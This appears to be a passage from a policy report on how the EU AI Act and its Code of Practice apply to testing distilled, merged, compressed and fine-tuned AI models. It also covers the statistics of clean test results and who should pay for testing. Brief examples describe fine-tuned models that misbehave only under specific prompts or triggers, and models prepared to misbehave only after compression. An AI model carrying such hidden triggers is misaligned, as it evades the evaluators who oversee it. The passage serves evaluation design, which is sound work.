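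The guidelines also leave it unclear whether the second company has modified the teacher, since it never changed the teacher's weights. Endal and colleagues cite Hacker and Holweg, who argue that distillation can be a substantial modification.

The rules are stricter for merging, where the provider has to add up the computation used to produce all the weights it combined. Merging two unrelated models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP would give a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for the presumption of systemic risk, although the merging itself takes almost no computation.

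The European Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the main pretraining run as part of that model's lifecycle, partly because distillation, quantisation and merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. The provider's existing duties for the original model therefore also cover a quantised version, and the provider must keep the risk assessment up to date. It is less clear whether those duties cover a smaller student model that had its own pretraining run.

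### When the Code of Practice calls for new tests

The Act leaves the details of testing to a voluntary code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what signatories promise to do about systemic risk. Endal and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral among the companies that have committed to it. Other providers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act.

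Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before they first release a model. They also run lighter tests during development and after release, at trigger points they choose in advance. A trigger point might be a date, an amount of training, a new stage of development, or a decision to give the model more tools or computation. Intermediate versions can therefore get some testing, but each company decides which ones.

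Signatories must update the assessment when a model's capabilities or propensities change materially, for example through further post-training, new tools or more computation per task. If they made the change deliberately and plan to release the changed model, they must finish a full assessment first. They also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

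The word "materially" is the weak point, because a developer may not know how much a model has changed until after testing it. The decision to run a new assessment therefore depends heavily on the lighter tests. The GPT-4o models that Dubiński and colleagues trained partly on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions until the prompt asked for a Python format. A developer whose lighter tests included only the standard questions could have concluded in good faith that no new assessment was necessary.

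The full assessment is more demanding and addresses several reasons why a test can miss an ability. Testers must elicit at least as much from the model as the people likely to misuse it could, and the Code mentions fine-tuning as one way to do this. They must also give the model the tools that users are expected to have. Evaluation teams get access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to find refusals or software bugs that lower the scores. The Code suggests giving them at least 20 business days for most risks and evaluation methods. Signatories must also leave a safety margin in case the tests missed some of the model's abilities.

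### Smaller versions of a model already assessed

Developers often release a large model together with smaller and cheaper ones. Under the EU Code of Practice, a company can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" relative to one it has already assessed, called the safe reference model. The FAR.AI talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a developer that trains Claude's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models at the same time, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet.

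To use this clause, the company has to meet three conditions for each risk:

- It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

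The company can then release the model without an independent outside evaluation and does not have to give outside testers free access afterward. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another one or complete the work it skipped.

This is a sensible way to avoid repeating expensive tests on a weaker model. The benchmark condition is also fairly strict, because a clearly higher score on a single relevant test should disqualify the model unless the gain adds no material risk. But a low score can be misleading. One student model in the OpenThoughts comparison improved greatly on average but fell below chance on Humanity's Last Exam. If this happened on a hazard test, a more dangerous model could look safer than its reference model.

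Models with similar scores can also differ in how easily later training brings out an ability. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, filtering's advantage over circuit breaking became clear only after fine-tuning. A company that plans to release the weights should therefore compare the new model with its reference after fine-tuning both.

The reference model may have had little testing. Under the Code, a company can use a reference model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, even if that model never had a full assessment, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

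### A procedure for testing derived models

The table lists six steps for testing a derived model and compares them with the Code. A "recommendation" is inferred from the experiments and is not based on any established rule or custom.

| Step | Rule for signatories of the Code | Basis for other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Record the base model, teachers and training data | Required in part: they must describe training methods and data | Customary on Hugging Face for the base model; a recommendation for teachers |
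| Run the base model's hazard tests on the exact version for release | Required before release if the model has changed materially | Recommendation |
| Allow tools and many attempts, without refusals | Required, but with no set number of attempts | UK AISI and CAISI used tools, repeated attempts and reduced safeguards in their cyber tests |
| Compare answers with the base model's on open-ended prompts | Open-ended testing required, comparison not | Recommendation |
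| Fine-tune before measuring, if others will be able to | Required if likely misusers could do it | OpenAI did this for gpt-oss |
| Retest after compression or merging | Required only if the model has changed materially | Recommendation |

Developers should record a derived model's **lineage**: the exact base model and its ancestors, every teacher, the sources of the training data, and any merging or compression. Writing this down during training is much easier than reconstructing it later, as the dispute over Kimi K3 shows.

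The record should also include the system prompts used in training, because a trait may appear mainly when the model is given the same prompt, as one Qwen model's preference for wolves did. Testers also need to know what the training data was about. Few people would think to ask a model about a fishing trip unless they knew it had been trained on recipes for poisonous fish dishes.

If the developer downloaded the base model, it should check that the weights belong to the version it thinks it has. Comparing the weights takes little time and can catch a mismatch like the one Altaf found in OLMo 2 1B.

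Testers should use the exact version planned for release, with the same weights, numerical precision, adapters, system prompt and tools. If users can change the system prompt, testers should also try others. They should rerun the same tests on the base model under the same conditions, since an old score may reflect a different prompt or a smaller token limit.

A derived model that has learned a new subject needs more than the base model's tests. For instance, a version trained on laboratory protocols needs a test of laboratory troubleshooting, even if the general model never did. The lineage record helps the tester decide which tests to add.

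Testers who want to know what a model can do should give it tools and many attempts, and should use a version that doesn't refuse, if one is available. They should then test the released version separately to see how well its safeguards work, because testing only that version doesn't separate what the model can do from what its safeguards block. They should also try more than one inference budget, since the ranking of two models can depend on it, as it apparently did in OpenAI's study of reasoning traces.

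The number of attempts a model gets at each test task should reflect how people could use it. Someone who can check whether a program works can ask for it 100 times and keep the best answer, but someone who can't recognise correct medical advice has to rely on the first answer. Reporting pass@1 (the success rate on a single attempt) and pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) covers both cases.

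### What a clean test rules out

If a model never shows a dangerous behaviour in a test, the rate of that behaviour may still be above zero. Suppose the true rate is p and the tester makes n independent attempts. The chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)^n. The largest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5 per cent of the time is the usual 95 per cent upper bound, which comes from solving

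(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3. The bound is therefore approximately

p = 3/n

| Clean attempts | Upper bound on the rate | Cases per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A model that completes 300 test attempts without misbehaving could still misbehave 1 per cent of the time. If the test measures an ability, a user can raise the chance of success by retrying. A model that succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

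The bound applies only to prompts like those tested. The model trained on fish recipes gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when someone mentioned a fishing trip. If one ordinary request in 10,000 mentioned such a trip and the model behaved well otherwise, a tester would need to sample about 345,000 requests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. A tester who knew what the model was trained on could look for the problem far more efficiently.

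The attempts also have to be independent. Ten answers to each of 30 questions make 300 attempts, but if the result depends mostly on the question, they give little more information than 30 independent attempts would. The bound is then about 10 per cent. To test propensity, it is usually better to ask many questions once each than a few questions many times. To test whether a model can ever solve one hard problem, the tester needs repeated attempts at that problem.

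Grading errors raise the bound further. If an automatic judge detects only 80 per cent of bad answers, 300 apparently clean attempts count as 240, and the bound becomes 1.25 per cent. Testers can estimate the judge's detection rate by giving it answers they already know to be bad.

Small numbers are also hard to interpret when the tester compares two models. Suppose three of 300 answers from the derived model are harmful, and none of 300 from the base model are. If both models had the same low rate, all three harmful answers would still come from the derived model about one time in eight. With five harmful answers, the chance falls to about one in 32. A difference of two or three cases is therefore a reason to collect more answers, but it doesn't prove that training caused a change.

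### Comparing with the base and fine-tuning first

Comparing the base and derived models' answers to open-ended prompts can reveal dangers that the hazard tests leave out. For example, Kempf and colleagues used this method to detect harmful advice from a model trained on risky financial tips. A developer that has the weights can also use model-diffing methods to search for changes that rarely show up in answers.

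The choice of prompts matters more than the choice of comparison tool. Ordinary user requests show what most people will encounter, but they rarely require advanced skills. The tester should add difficult tasks and prompts that resemble the training data in subject or format. If the comparison reveals something new, such as more detailed chemistry, the tester should test that skill properly, because a difference in style can look like a difference in ability.

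It makes sense to fine-tune a model before testing it if other people will be able to train it, either because the developer is releasing the weights or because it sells fine-tuning as a service. The tester should first try several kinds of training on a deliberately hidden ability, then report the best result they produce in the actual test.

The operator of a fine-tuning service decides how many examples customers may submit and which training methods they may use, so it can test close to those limits. It can also screen the data and test each customer's model before deploying it. Data screening alone isn't enough, because harmless-looking data can pass on both traits and hazardous skills.

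Nobody can set such limits on weights that anyone can download. The developer has to estimate what a capable outsider might do, and should repeat the test as training methods improve. If later results are worse, it can't recall the weights, but it can warn others and take the findings into account before its next release.

### Compressed and merged versions

There is less evidence that compressed and merged models need retesting. Small changes to the weights can have large effects, as Altaf's test with random noise showed, but compression is designed to avoid this kind of damage. A more serious concern is that someone can prepare a model to misbehave only after compression. A developer who starts from a stranger's model can't rule this out by testing the uncompressed version.

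Merging models could bring together skills that neither parent had in full. The experiments in which models learned to combine skills used reinforcement learning, not merging, so they give a reason to test merged models but don't show that merging will have the same effect.

A short retest is probably enough at first. Testers can give the original and compressed models the same prompts, compare their scores and refusals, and run the full set of hazard tests if the results differ noticeably. They should compare a merged model with each of its parent models. Developers can save money by compressing the model before the final round of tests, so that the version they test most thoroughly is the one they release.

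### Cost, and who should pay

Generating answers costs far less than having experts mark them. A test with 100 problems, 128 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt would produce 128 million tokens, which would cost $256 at an illustrative price of $2 per million. Long tasks with tools could cost many times more. An expert who spent five minutes marking each of the 12,800 answers would need more than 1,000 hours. Testers therefore have to rely mostly on automatic marking and have experts check a sample.

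The cost of fine-tuning varies widely. The longest run by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two chips, while OpenAI assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. Requiring a test that assumes such an attacker would be unreasonable for a small company that adapts a model to answer customers' emails.

Developers can keep costs down by testing in stages, as the Code does with its lighter tests and full assessments. For every derived model, they could record the lineage, run a short set of hazard tests and compare some answers with the base model's. They would move on to expert marking and fine-tuning only if the scores rose, the training data touched on a hazardous subject, or they planned to release the weights of a capable model. This approach will miss some changes, but most of the money would go to testing the models where a mistake would do the most harm.

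When the modifier is small, the original provider should pay for most of the expensive testing. It has the hazard tests and the experts, and it benefits when others use its model. One thorough round of fine-tuning can also inform everyone who later builds on the model. The guidelines support this. If a provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of modifications above the one-third threshold, that implies it should foresee many of those below it. The Code also requires safeguards that are sufficiently robust to fine-tuning attacks, given how the provider releases the model.

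The modifier still has to do some of the work, because only it knows what data it used and how its customers will use the model. A small company can reasonably keep a lineage record, test its final version in its own setting and report surprising behaviour to the original provider. If the company uses a fine-tuning service, the service's operator can run the standard hazard tests for it and spread the cost across all the service's customers.

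This arrangement depends on the original provider having a duty to test, and many providers have no such duty. By the Commission's formula, pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens took about 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about one-thirteenth of the threshold for systemic risk. Unless the Act covers the model for another reason, its provider has no duty to evaluate it for systemic risks, and someone who fine-tunes it doesn't acquire one. Models of about this size showed some of the largest gains from distillation. The provider and the fine-tuner probably wouldn't pay for a full assessment voluntarily. Public bodies could partly make up for this by offering small developers a shared set of hazard tests and by testing the most widely used derived models themselves.
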